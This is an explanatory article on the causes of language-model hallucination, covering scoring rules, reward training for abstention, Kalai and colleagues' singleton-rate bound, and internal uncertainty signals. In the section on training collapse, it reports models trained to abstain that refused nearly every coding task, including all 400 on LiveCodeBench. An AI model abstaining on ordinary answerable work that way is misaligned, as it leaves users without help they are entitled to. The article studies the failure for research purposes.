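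They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. The binary reward gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while the combined reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six datasets not used in training, the calibration error was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after training with the binary reward, and 0.21 after training with the combined reward.

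The combined reward also made the model's stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After binary training, it did no better than chance, but after training with the combined reward, a right answer had a 69% chance of being given higher confidence than a wrong one. Prompting had much less effect than the reward. Asking the binary-trained model to analyse its uncertainty first only lowered its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34.

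This training barely changed how many answers were wrong. It reduces hallucination, in the sense of falsehoods presented as fact, provided users see the confidence figure or a rule turns low confidence into "I don't know". When Mohamadi and colleagues tried such a rule on the competition problems, it scored as well as their own method when errors carried no penalty, but worse when they did.

### How training can collapse into abstention

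Rewarding a model for abstaining can lead it to abstain on nearly every task. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B to write programs or print a marker to abstain. In the baseline run, a program that passed the tests earned 1 and everything else earned 0. After training, 62% of all the model's samples on held-out tasks were wrong programs. A diagnostic run changed only the reward for abstaining, from 0 to 0.1. The resulting model abstained 97.5% of the time, passed 1.5% and failed 1.0%. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, it abstained on all 400 tasks.

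Even a reward of 0.1 for abstaining can do this if most tasks are hard for the model. An attempt earns p on average, where p is the chance of passing, so abstaining is better whenever p is below 10%. An error penalty of about 0.11 sets the same threshold. If the model passes a certain task one time in twenty, an attempt earns 0.05 on average, half the reward for abstaining. When most tasks are this hard, abstaining is the better response most of the time. The tasks probably were hard for a model of this size, as 178 of the 200 in the validation set came from APPS, a collection that includes many competition problems.

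GRPO can make the small reward act like a large one. If seven attempts at a task fail and the eighth response is an abstention, the rewards are seven zeros and one 0.1. The standard formula then gives the abstention an advantage of +2.65. A correct program worth a full point would get the same advantage among seven failures, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the difference in size.

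This explains why the model would abstain on hard tasks, but not why it would abstain on every task. If the model passes 2% of the time on the hardest four fifths of the tasks and 60% of the time on the rest, abstaining only on the hard ones would earn an average of 0.20 per task. Attempting everything would earn about 0.14, and always abstaining would earn the least, 0.10.

Training could still lead the model to abstain on almost every task, in two steps. First, the same weights produce the responses to every task, so updates from the many hard tasks make the abstention marker more likely on the easy ones too, perhaps before the model has learned to tell easy tasks from hard ones. Second, learning stalls when all eight responses in a group are abstentions, because they earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model gets no signal that an attempt would have earned a higher reward.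 If a model abstains 97.5% of the time on every task, about 82% of its groups consist entirely of abstentions.

This account is an inference from the rewards and the training method, and Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment only once. But other results are consistent with it. In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, but only 10% by step 300. The model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) draws the same distinction between temporary and permanent over-abstention.

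*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of such collapses and calls it a "dynamical caveat" to Kalai and colleagues' programme. According to this theory, abstention can also disable the extra term that many training methods use to keep a model close to its starting version. The paper's proposed fix resembles Damani and colleagues' reward, which scores the model's stated confidence and so does not need abstention as a separate action.

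The threshold alone does not predict when a collapse will happen. The table lists six runs by the threshold that their rewards imply.

| Run | Reward for correct / abstention / error | Threshold | Final abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, programming | 1 / 0.1 / 0 | 10% | 97.5% |
| Wei and colleagues, facts with documents | 1 / −0.5 / −1 | 25% | 15.4% |
| Wei and colleagues, facts with documents | 1 / 0 / −1 | 50% | 24.0% |
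| Wei and colleagues, facts with documents | 1 / 0.5 / −1 | 75% | 33.7% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, mathematics | 1 / 0 / −10 | 91% | 34.4% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, puzzles | 1 / 0 / −20 | 95% | about 100% |

In Wei and colleagues' three runs, abstention rises smoothly with the threshold, as the theory of the best policy would suggest. But the run with the lowest threshold in the table is one of the two that collapsed. One likely reason Wei and colleagues' runs did not collapse is that Llama could already answer about half of their questions before training, so attempts kept earning rewards. The runs also differ in model, task and length of training, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. It does show that a scoring rule determines which policy would be best, but the policy a model reaches also depends on where it starts and how training proceeds.

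Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by adjusting rewards during training. Agarwal and colleagues trained a second model to look for bugs in programs written by the first, and a controller switched between eight sets of rewards according to the results. The error rate on held-out tasks fell from 62% to 29% without a collapse, even though every set gave some reward for abstaining. On LiveCodeBench the error rate was 57%, compared with 84% for a pair of models trained with fixed binary rewards. However, the model also solved fewer tasks overall than that pair.

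*TIAR* (2026) examines a reward for abstention that grows as the model's success rate on a question falls. Under GRPO, a higher abstention reward raises the group's average reward, which reduces the advantage of a correct answer. In the earlier example with one correct answer, two abstentions and five errors, raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.75 would cut the correct answer's advantage from 2.12 to 1.47. The model then learns less from rare successes on hard questions. In *TIAR*'s test, accuracy was only 0.76% lower than under a fixed three-valued reward.

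### Which meaning of "alone" has causal evidence

Of the three meanings of "alone", only the last, in which the new scores become the reward in post-training, has direct causal evidence. Researchers started from the same model, changed the rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors, and got models that made far fewer errors. Publishing new scores doesn't change any model by itself. For the case where developers use those scores to choose between models, the evidence is only that recalculating the scores puts a different model first. To show that hallucination falls as a result, a developer would have to change how it chooses models and report what happened.

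The training experiments also provide limited evidence about commercial models. The models trained with altered rewards had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have. Commercial post-training also mixes verifiable rewards with others, including rewards learned from human preferences, which may have the opposite effect.

A laboratory can change its rewards without waiting for any benchmark. Ravikumar acknowledges this objection, noting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved abstention through post-training aimed at honesty while the main benchmarks kept their scoring, but argues that these gains are partial and that accuracy leaderboards select against the methods that produce them. Wei and colleagues' results show how much accuracy such a method can lose. Without documents, the three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 6 points for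 Llama and 10 for Qwen, compared with the binary reward.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a laboratory would reject a more cautious model because its accuracy was lower. Release pages list the chosen model's scores, but they rarely describe the rejected candidates, the figures used to choose between them or the rewards used in training. Several of Kalai and colleagues worked at OpenAI, so they were well placed to know how developers use scores. But they describe the practice only in general terms and document no case of a developer rejecting a model for this reason.

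## What pretraining contributes whatever the scoring

Post-training applies rewards to a base model that already makes up birthdays it has not learned. The model imitates text by people who mostly knew their subject, such as obituaries that give a date of birth because the family knew it. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often such a model must state falsehoods, and their proof does not depend on benchmark scores.

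The proof has to account for models that never err. A program that always prints "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that copies sentences out of an error-free training text. Both are poor models of language, so the theorem needs a term that measures this failure.

### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. For Einstein's birthday, V contains one date and E contains 364. Any language model assigns a probability to each text, and the proof uses these probabilities to turn the model into a judge:

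1. Build a test in which half the texts are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors, drawn evenly from E.
2. Label a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Otherwise label it "error".
3. Count the share of the test that this procedure labels wrongly.

The theorem links that share to the rate at which the model writes errors:

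err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text written by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of mislabelled texts in the test ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. Let T be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ is the gap between how often the model writes texts from T and how often they occur in the training distribution.

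The proof treats the two kinds of mislabelling separately. If an error lies above the threshold, the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, while the test contains it with probability 1/(2|E|), so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other kind is a valid text below the threshold. Suppose such texts make up 20% of the training distribution, and so 10% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also writes below-threshold texts 20% of the time. Valid texts can account for very little of that 20%, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of it must therefore be errors, which is again twice the 10% that such texts contribute to err_iiv.

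A small example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the training distribution mentions 1,000 people equally often, always in the form "X's birthday is D". There are then 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. A base model has learned 800 of the birthdays and, for each of the other 200 people, spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each statement about those 200 people gets a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold, so the judge rejects them all, including the 200 true ones. The table compares this model with three that make no errors.

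| Model | 2 × err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned 800 birthdays, guesses the rest | 0.200 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.199 |
| Only repeats the 800 birthdays | 0.200 | 0.200 | −0.003 | 0 |
| Always prints "I don't know" | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.003 | 0 |
| Has learned all 1,000 birthdays | 0 | 0 | −0.003 | 0 |

In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) make similar checks on models that never err. The copying model in the second row avoids errors by never mentioning 200 of the people, who make up a fifth of the training distribution, which is why its δ is 0.2.

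### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining lowers a quantity called cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from the training distribution, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to x. Suppose the texts in T have a total probability of 0.9 under the model but make up only 0.8 of real text. Multiply their probabilities by 1 + α and rescale everything so that the total is still 1. Horokh and Rizzo give the resulting change in the loss as

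log(1 + 0.9α) − 0.8 × log(1 + α)

At α = 0, the loss increases with α at a rate of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, which is δ. Making α slightly negative would therefore lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. Once it does, a small change in α can't lower the loss, so δ is zero.

This argument assumes a model flexible enough to make the adjustment. It also concerns the loss on the whole distribution of text. A model that trains repeatedly on a small sample can lower its loss on that sample by memorizing it, which leaves δ large.

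A small δ is a weak requirement, since a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero despite having learned no facts. The OpenAI preprint supports the assumption that δ is small with a chart of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, which was good after pretraining and worse after reinforcement learning. This evidence is indirect because confidence in options A to D is not the same as δ.

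The proof's bound holds for any design that fits the distribution of text equally well, whether or not it uses a transformer or predicts one word at a time. Ackermann and Emanuilov, by contrast, blame the transformer for hallucination.

### Counting facts that appear once

The bound is not very informative until one knows how hard the judging task is. Kalai and colleagues can calculate that difficulty for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

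They assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. The training text sometimes gives this answer and sometimes abstains, and an abstention always counts as valid. If the text never answers a question, the correct answer cannot have influenced training, so it could just as well be drawn afterward. However the judge has already labeled the possible answers, it will then be wrong half the time on average. Doubling this gives an error rate roughly equal to the share of answers in the training distribution that concern facts the model has never seen.

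That share has to be estimated from the facts the model has seen, and Alan Turing found a way to do this. If a fifth of the examples so far concern a fact that has come up only once, then about a fifth of future examples will concern a fact that has not come up at all. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

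err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. Take a singleton rate of 0.2, 364 wrong dates per birthday, 100 million examples and δ = 0. The second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015, so the model must err at least 18% of the time. With 10,000 examples the third term alone is 0.90, and the bound falls to −0.71, which says nothing. It becomes positive at about 330,000 examples.

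Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can come close to this limit. For 100 million examples, their method has an error rate of at most about 20%, which is close to the best possible result.

The theorem uses singletons, the facts a model has seen once, to estimate how many facts it has never seen. It does not imply that models hallucinate the singletons themselves. The method that comes close to the limit memorises all of them and errs only on facts it has never seen. A real network may also fail to recall a fact it has seen once, which would add to its errors.

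Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. In the formula, the first 20% is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. If 100 examples mention 20 people once each and 8 people ten times each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 28 people are singletons. The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement of any real training set.

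The theorem also rules out adding "I don't know" to the training text as a cure. A calibrated base model abstains as often as the people who wrote that text did, but they abstained when they themselves lacked the answer. The model would need to abstain when it lacks the answer, and fitting the text more closely does not teach it to do so.

### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns tested an earlier version of the theorem in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in February 2026. Kalai and Vempala had published that version in 2024, and it left out questions and abstentions. Under it, the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate minus miscalibration, apart from small terms.

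Miao and Kearns first experimented with bigram models, which generate each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, taken from the film database IMDb. They varied how often facts were repeated, trained each model on 10,000 examples and had it generate 10,000 new ones. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

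A perfectly calibrated model would have had to hallucinate about 100% of the time at the top of that range. The result can still satisfy the theorem, which allows a 50% hallucination rate there if miscalibration is at least about 50%, and miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate. The exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not check it strictly. Their results therefore support the direction of the effect more than its size.

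They then fine-tuned four small transformers on synthetic biographies, each giving a person's name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. The training sets had singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on sets with fewer singletons again hallucinated less and also learned faster.

Miao and Kearns deliberately worsened calibration while holding the singleton rate at about 28%. When they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times during the last third of training, miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate of T5-Small, the smallest of the four models, fell by roughly 40%. In the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages did not help any of the four models.

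These rates describe free generation, in which the prompt doesn't name a person. Repetition makes the model write more often about people it has learned well, which moves it towards the copying model in the table above. Miao and Kearns also measured errors when a prompt named the person and asked for one detail, as when someone asks a chatbot for a particular person's birthday. For T5-Small, that error rate ended up about where it had been before the repetition, while ordinary training continued to lower it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that calibration and hallucination are linked, but weak evidence that repetition is a remedy.

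The test was also not fully independent of the theory. The journal lists the paper's reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", presumably Kalai and Vempala.

### Errors that rare facts do not explain

Invented references are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, but the singleton explanation doesn't account for them well. Publications tend to appear many times in training text, such as on the author's web page, in announcements and in the reference lists of other works. Their singleton rate should therefore be low, yet models still make up titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, but they do not test this explanation.

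Letter counting gives a clearer case of a poor model. The OpenAI preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 each time. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as the preprint assumes, the difference comes from the model rather than from missing facts.

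A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from only the two before it. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after each, and likewise "his mind". If these are the only two completions and the prompts are equally common, the model will be wrong half the time, however much text it is trained on.

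The answers to some questions are too hard to compute. For example, a model cannot be expected to decrypt a soundly encrypted message without the key, whatever its training data contain. "I don't know" is a valid answer here, so the difficulty prevents the model from giving the correct answer but does not force it to give a false one.

The theorems assume that the training data contains no errors, so any errors in it are an additional source of hallucination. A base model trained on many repetitions of a popular misconception will tend to repeat it. According to the OpenAI preprint, post-training reduces some of these errors, including conspiracy theories. An error penalty may do little about the rest, because a model may assign high confidence to a claim that appears often in its training text.

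### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the stronger claim that no language model can avoid hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) draws on that paper and sets out two proofs of this sort.

The first uses diagonalisation, a method that goes back to Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. List every model in some class that a computer could enumerate, and list every possible input. Now define the "truth" so that on the first input it differs from the first model's output, on the second input from the second model's output, and so on. Every model in the list is then wrong about at least one input. Mohsin and colleagues extend this to infinitely many inputs per model. (The formula they print picks each model only once, but a rule that returns to every model again and again repairs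 it.)

The proof validly shows that no model in the list can be right about every conceivable truth. But it relies on a truth constructed to defeat the models, and it does not show that birthdays or chemical symbols are like that. It also counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, so "I don't know" is treated as wrong, just as it is in binary grading.

Their other proof concerns the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure answers this correctly for every program. So any model that always answers yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. If it were wrong only finitely often, the model combined with a table of correct answers for those cases would solve the halting problem.

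Here the model has no option to abstain. A program that runs the code for a minute, then outputs "it stops" if the code has stopped and "I don't know" otherwise, never gives a false answer. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could refuse, but object that refusing "reveals incompleteness". They are right, but this concedes the point, because an incomplete answer isn't false.

The OpenAI preprint gives a similar answer. It describes a system that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator to give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it abstains far more often than human authors do. It is therefore badly calibrated in the sense of δ, which makes it consistent with the theorem about base models.

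The system in this reply is of little use as a chatbot. The preprint cites work by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, showing that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. So although a model that never hallucinates is possible, it may not be able to keep the breadth of today's chatbots. The inevitability proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, which is a limit on knowledge.

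### What is left for scoring to change

Because the lower bound subtracts δ, it doesn't set a minimum error rate for a post-trained assistant. With a singleton rate of 0.2 and 100 million examples, the bound falls to zero once δ reaches 0.18. Post-training can raise δ that far by teaching the model to abstain where an author would have given a date.

A model can hallucinate less without reporting its confidence less accurately, because "calibration" has two meanings here. A small δ means the model writes likely and unlikely texts about as often as human authors do. The calibration error that Damani and colleagues measured concerns stated confidence. An assistant that abstains on every birthday it has not learned departs from the training text but can still report its confidence accurately.

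The two explanations of hallucination are therefore compatible. Pretraining leaves the model with gaps in its knowledge and a tendency to write as if it had none. When the model lacks a fact and nothing else supplies it, the result can be an error, an abstention or a lucky guess. Scoring can affect how often each occurs, through selection or through rewards that teach abstention, but it does not supply the missing fact.

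The earlier example shows how much changing the scoring can achieve in the best case. Suppose the model is asked once about each of the 1,000 people. It knows 800 of the birthdays, and if it guesses the other 200, it will get about 199 of them wrong on average. If it abstains on exactly those 200, it makes no errors, and its accuracy falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But accuracy stays at 80% whatever the penalty, and the model would need more training text, a search or some other source to give users the missing dates.

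Real questions rarely divide so neatly into those a model can answer and those it can't. GPT-5-mini's extra guesses on SimpleQA were right about one time in eleven, far more often than random guesses at a birthday would be. With such partial knowledge, a model that abstains gives up more correct answers. The best case also assumes that the model can tell which 200 birthdays it is missing, and none of these theorems shows that it can.

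## Whether a model can tell what it does not know

Abstaining helps only if a model has some internal sign of which answers are likely to be wrong, and Ackermann and Emanuilov deny that a transformer can have one.

Their argument has three steps:

1. A transformer has to produce a next word and has no mechanism for withholding one. It does not guess instead of staying silent, because guessing is all it can do.
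2. Its "confidence" is a statistic about text. A low probability means that the training text held few similar passages, and it looks the same whether a fact is rare, contradictory or missing altogether.
3. A model can learn to write "I don't know", but only as another pattern of words, which appears when a prompt resembles those that drew the phrase in training. Without such cues the model fills the gap with something plausible, however strongly its training rewarded abstention.

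The first step proves little, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of words, and a model that prints it has avoided a false answer. The second is a fair description, but a model that fits it can still abstain usefully. A smoke alarm has no concept of fire, yet it works because fires usually produce smoke. Similarly, a scoring rule needs only some quantity inside the model that tends to differ between right and wrong answers. How often a fact appeared in the training text is a good candidate, since a model is more likely to be wrong about facts it has rarely or never seen. The argument therefore depends on the third step, an empirical claim about how well such cues carry over to new questions.

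### What the checker experiment tested

The evidence for that claim comes from an earlier experiment. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, tested an external checker on questions about rivers in the United States. They took facts about 9,538 rivers from DBpedia, a public database built from Wikipedia, and stored them as a graph of 118,047 statements, each linking a subject to a value or another object. The system then works like this:

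1. It retrieves the part of the graph that bears on the question.
2. A language model writes an answer with those facts in its prompt.
3. Another program extracts each claim from the answer.
4. The checker looks up every claim in the graph and tests it against a set of rules, for example that a river's length must be above zero.
5. If a claim is missing from the graph or breaks a rule, the system prints "I don't know" in place of the answer.

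| System | Accuracy on river questions |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned on the facts | 8.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned to abstain | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with retrieved text | 89.5% |
| Graph retrieval with the checker | 89.1% |

With the checker, the system gave no false answers and all its abstentions were appropriate. A second test, on 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which, gave almost identical results.

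The perfect abstention score follows largely from the definition. Ackermann and Emanuilov count an abstention as appropriate if the graph does not support the claim, and the checker abstains mainly for that reason. A language model had filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes, so the checker could approve a statement that is false of the actual river. Ackermann and Emanuilov also assume that claim extraction never fails. The improvement in accuracy came from retrieval, since retrieval without a checker did just as well. The checker turned the remaining errors into abstentions, which is valuable where there is a reliable graph to check against, but most questions that people ask a chatbot have no such graph.

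The experiment did not test incentives, because it used no rewards or penalties. It tried to teach abstention only through supervised fine-tuning, in which Gemma imitated examples where "I don't know" replaced wrong answers. Afterwards 56.7% of Gemma's abstentions were appropriate, which Ackermann and Emanuilov call barely better than chance. But the original Gemma failed on 83% of the questions, so abstaining at random would have been appropriate about 83% of the time. By that standard the fine-tuned model did worse than chance. Since either kind of fine-tuning also halved Gemma's accuracy, a likelier explanation is that the training damaged a small model. Ackermann and Emanuilov also ran each condition only once.

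This is too little evidence for a conclusion about every transformer and every incentive. Wei and colleagues' three-valued reward is a counterexample, because it removed many more wrong answers than right ones without an external checker. In the earlier paper, Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves describe the checker as complementary to better training objectives.

### Signs of doubt inside the model

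Researchers were looking for usable signs that a model is unsure well before the argument about benchmarks. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) studied a method called P(True). The model proposes an answer and is then prompted to judge whether that answer is correct. The probability it assigns to "True" rather than "False" serves as a confidence score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) still uses this method as its baseline.

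P(True) shows that a model's outputs carry information about its errors, but not where in the network that information comes from. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the network's activity down into features, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and strengthened or weakened some to see how the response changed. One group of features represents being unable to answer and is active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Features for familiar people and topics suppress it. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name suppressed the "can't answer" features and the model said basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise, the features stayed active and the model apologised, saying it could find no record of him.

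These features directly affect the answer. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. Post-training seems to have linked whether the model recognizes a name to whether it declines to answer, because the same model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball" when it was outside the chat format. This mechanism is close to the internal correlate of "I do not know" that Ackermann and Emanuilov say a transformer lacks.

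However, the circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which suppressed the model's default of declining to answer, even though it could not name one of his papers. When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the model declined. The circuit also doesn't fully explain when the model declines, since activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan.

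In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the signal concerns the model's own knowledge. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and five datasets. The probes worked, but a probe that read a different model's activity generally predicted the first model's errors about as well. Any two of the models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of the factual questions, so most of the signal reflected how hard a question is for models in general.

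When Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at the questions on which two models differed, a probe on the model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern during reasoning, where early internal activity adds little to question difficulty in predicting which questions a model will get right, but still helps to separate right from wrong attempts at the same question. Difficulty cannot explain that, because it is the same for both attempts.

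A general sense of difficulty is useful for abstention even if it involves no self-knowledge. The user is spared a false birthday whether the model detected a gap in its own memory or recognised that the person was obscure. The strict form of the structural objection, that models have nothing to go on, is therefore wrong. A weaker form, that the signals they have miss many errors, still holds. Ashuach and colleagues cite work by Chi and colleagues in which a model showed the same internal activity when it retrieved a wrong fact as when it retrieved a right one. No error penalty could teach a model to abstain on such answers unless it found some other sign of the error.

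### Why calibration is not enough

A well-calibrated model may still be unable to pick out its errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold. The model would answer every question under a penalty of 1, which sets the confidence threshold at 50%, and none under a penalty of 3, which raises the threshold to 75%.

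Selective abstention needs discrimination, meaning that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination can change separately from calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If answers with a score of 0.9 turn out to be right 60% of the time, a developer can relabel the score as 0.6. Relabeling every score this way improves calibration but doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so right answers are no better separated from wrong ones.

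Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. If a doubt signal flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, it flags 440 answers, of which 320 are wrong and 120 are right.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Errors among answers given | Score if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 600 | 400 | 0 | 40% | 200 |
| Abstain on 440 at random | 336 | 224 | 440 | 40% | 112 |
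| Abstain on the 440 flagged | 480 | 80 | 440 | 14% | 400 |
| Abstain on those flagged by a better signal (90% and 10%) | 540 | 40 | 420 | 7% | 500 |

Abstaining on the flagged questions cuts the error rate among the answers given from 40% to about 14%, but also withholds 120 correct answers. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random leaves the error rate at 40%.

Whether avoiding errors is worth losing some right answers depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Flagged answers are right 27% of the time (120 out of 440), so abstaining on them raises the average score once the penalty exceeds 0.375. Unflagged answers are right 86% of the time, but once the penalty exceeds 6, they also lose points on average and the model should abstain on everything. For any penalty between 0.375 and 6, the best policy is to abstain only on flagged answers, because a yes-or-no signal offers no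 finer choice. With a graded confidence score, each threshold gives a different balance between right answers kept and errors avoided, and these balances form a curve.

### What fewer errors cost

Yona and colleagues plotted such a curve for a simulated model with 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They sampled confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, which they adjusted until calibration was nearly perfect. They then gradually raised the confidence threshold for answering. When wrong answers had fallen from 25% to 5% of all questions, the model was also withholding 52% of its right answers.

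Even then, about 12% of the answers the model still gave were wrong. Per hundred questions, it would keep about 36 of its 75 right answers and 5 of its 25 wrong ones, so 5 of its 41 remaining answers would be wrong. The 12% is comparable to the 14% in the worked example, but the 5% target is not, because it counts errors as a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstained.

The size of the loss depends on discrimination, which Yona and colleagues measure by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows the loss at different AUROC values when errors are cut from 25% to 5% of questions.

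| AUROC | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|
| 0.71 (the simulated model) | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% |

Published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, according to Yona and colleagues' review. The worked example uses 0.80, near the middle of that range. Some of those measurements come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, which are several generations old, so current models may be better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. The curve depends on the assumed distributions, and two models with the same AUROC may have to withhold different shares of their correct answers to reach a particular error rate. For that reason, Yona and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve.

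One proposal is to let the model label its guesses, which would avoid most of the loss. In the worked example, the model would begin its answers to the 440 flagged questions with a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but". The user would still get the 120 right answers among them, though with the same warning as the 320 wrong ones. The 80 wrong answers without a flag would still sound certain. Current models are poor at matching their wording to their internal confidence. On a scale where 0.5 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they match, leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. Hedging also depends on discrimination, because a warning is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

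### Can scoring pressure improve the signal?

A model can reduce errors by abstaining in two ways. It can move along its existing curve of right answers against errors, giving up some right answers to avoid wrong ones, or it can get a better curve, so that it loses fewer right answers for the same reduction in errors. A scoring rule can cause the first directly, by raising the confidence threshold for answering.

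Prompting can also reduce wrong answers. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had eleven models list the information a question requires, rate their confidence in each item, and answer only if the average was at least 0.9. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of questions. Of roughly 100 abstentions per model, about 31 replaced an error and 69 withheld an answer that the model otherwise got right. Abstaining at random would have avoided only about 13 errors, but the method still lost more than two correct answers for each error it avoided. The models' accuracies were also oddly similar, with the small Mistral 7B matching GPT-5.5, so something other than their knowledge may have limited the scores.

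Getting a better curve is harder, but a penalty gives developers a reason to try. Under accuracy scoring, the model in the worked example does best by answering every question, and it scores 600 with either signal. With a penalty of 1, the better signal raises its best score from 400 to 500. With the original signal and the same penalty, the model would also gain 100 points if it learned the answers to 100 more questions.

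The same reasoning applies to an external checker. On the river questions, retrieval alone was slightly more accurate than retrieval with the checker (89.5% against 89.1%), so adding the checker would not improve a system's place on an accuracy leaderboard. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, retrieval alone, which never abstains, would score 79 points per hundred questions, and retrieval with the checker would score 89. Penalised scoring would favour the solution that Ackermann and Emanuilov prefer.

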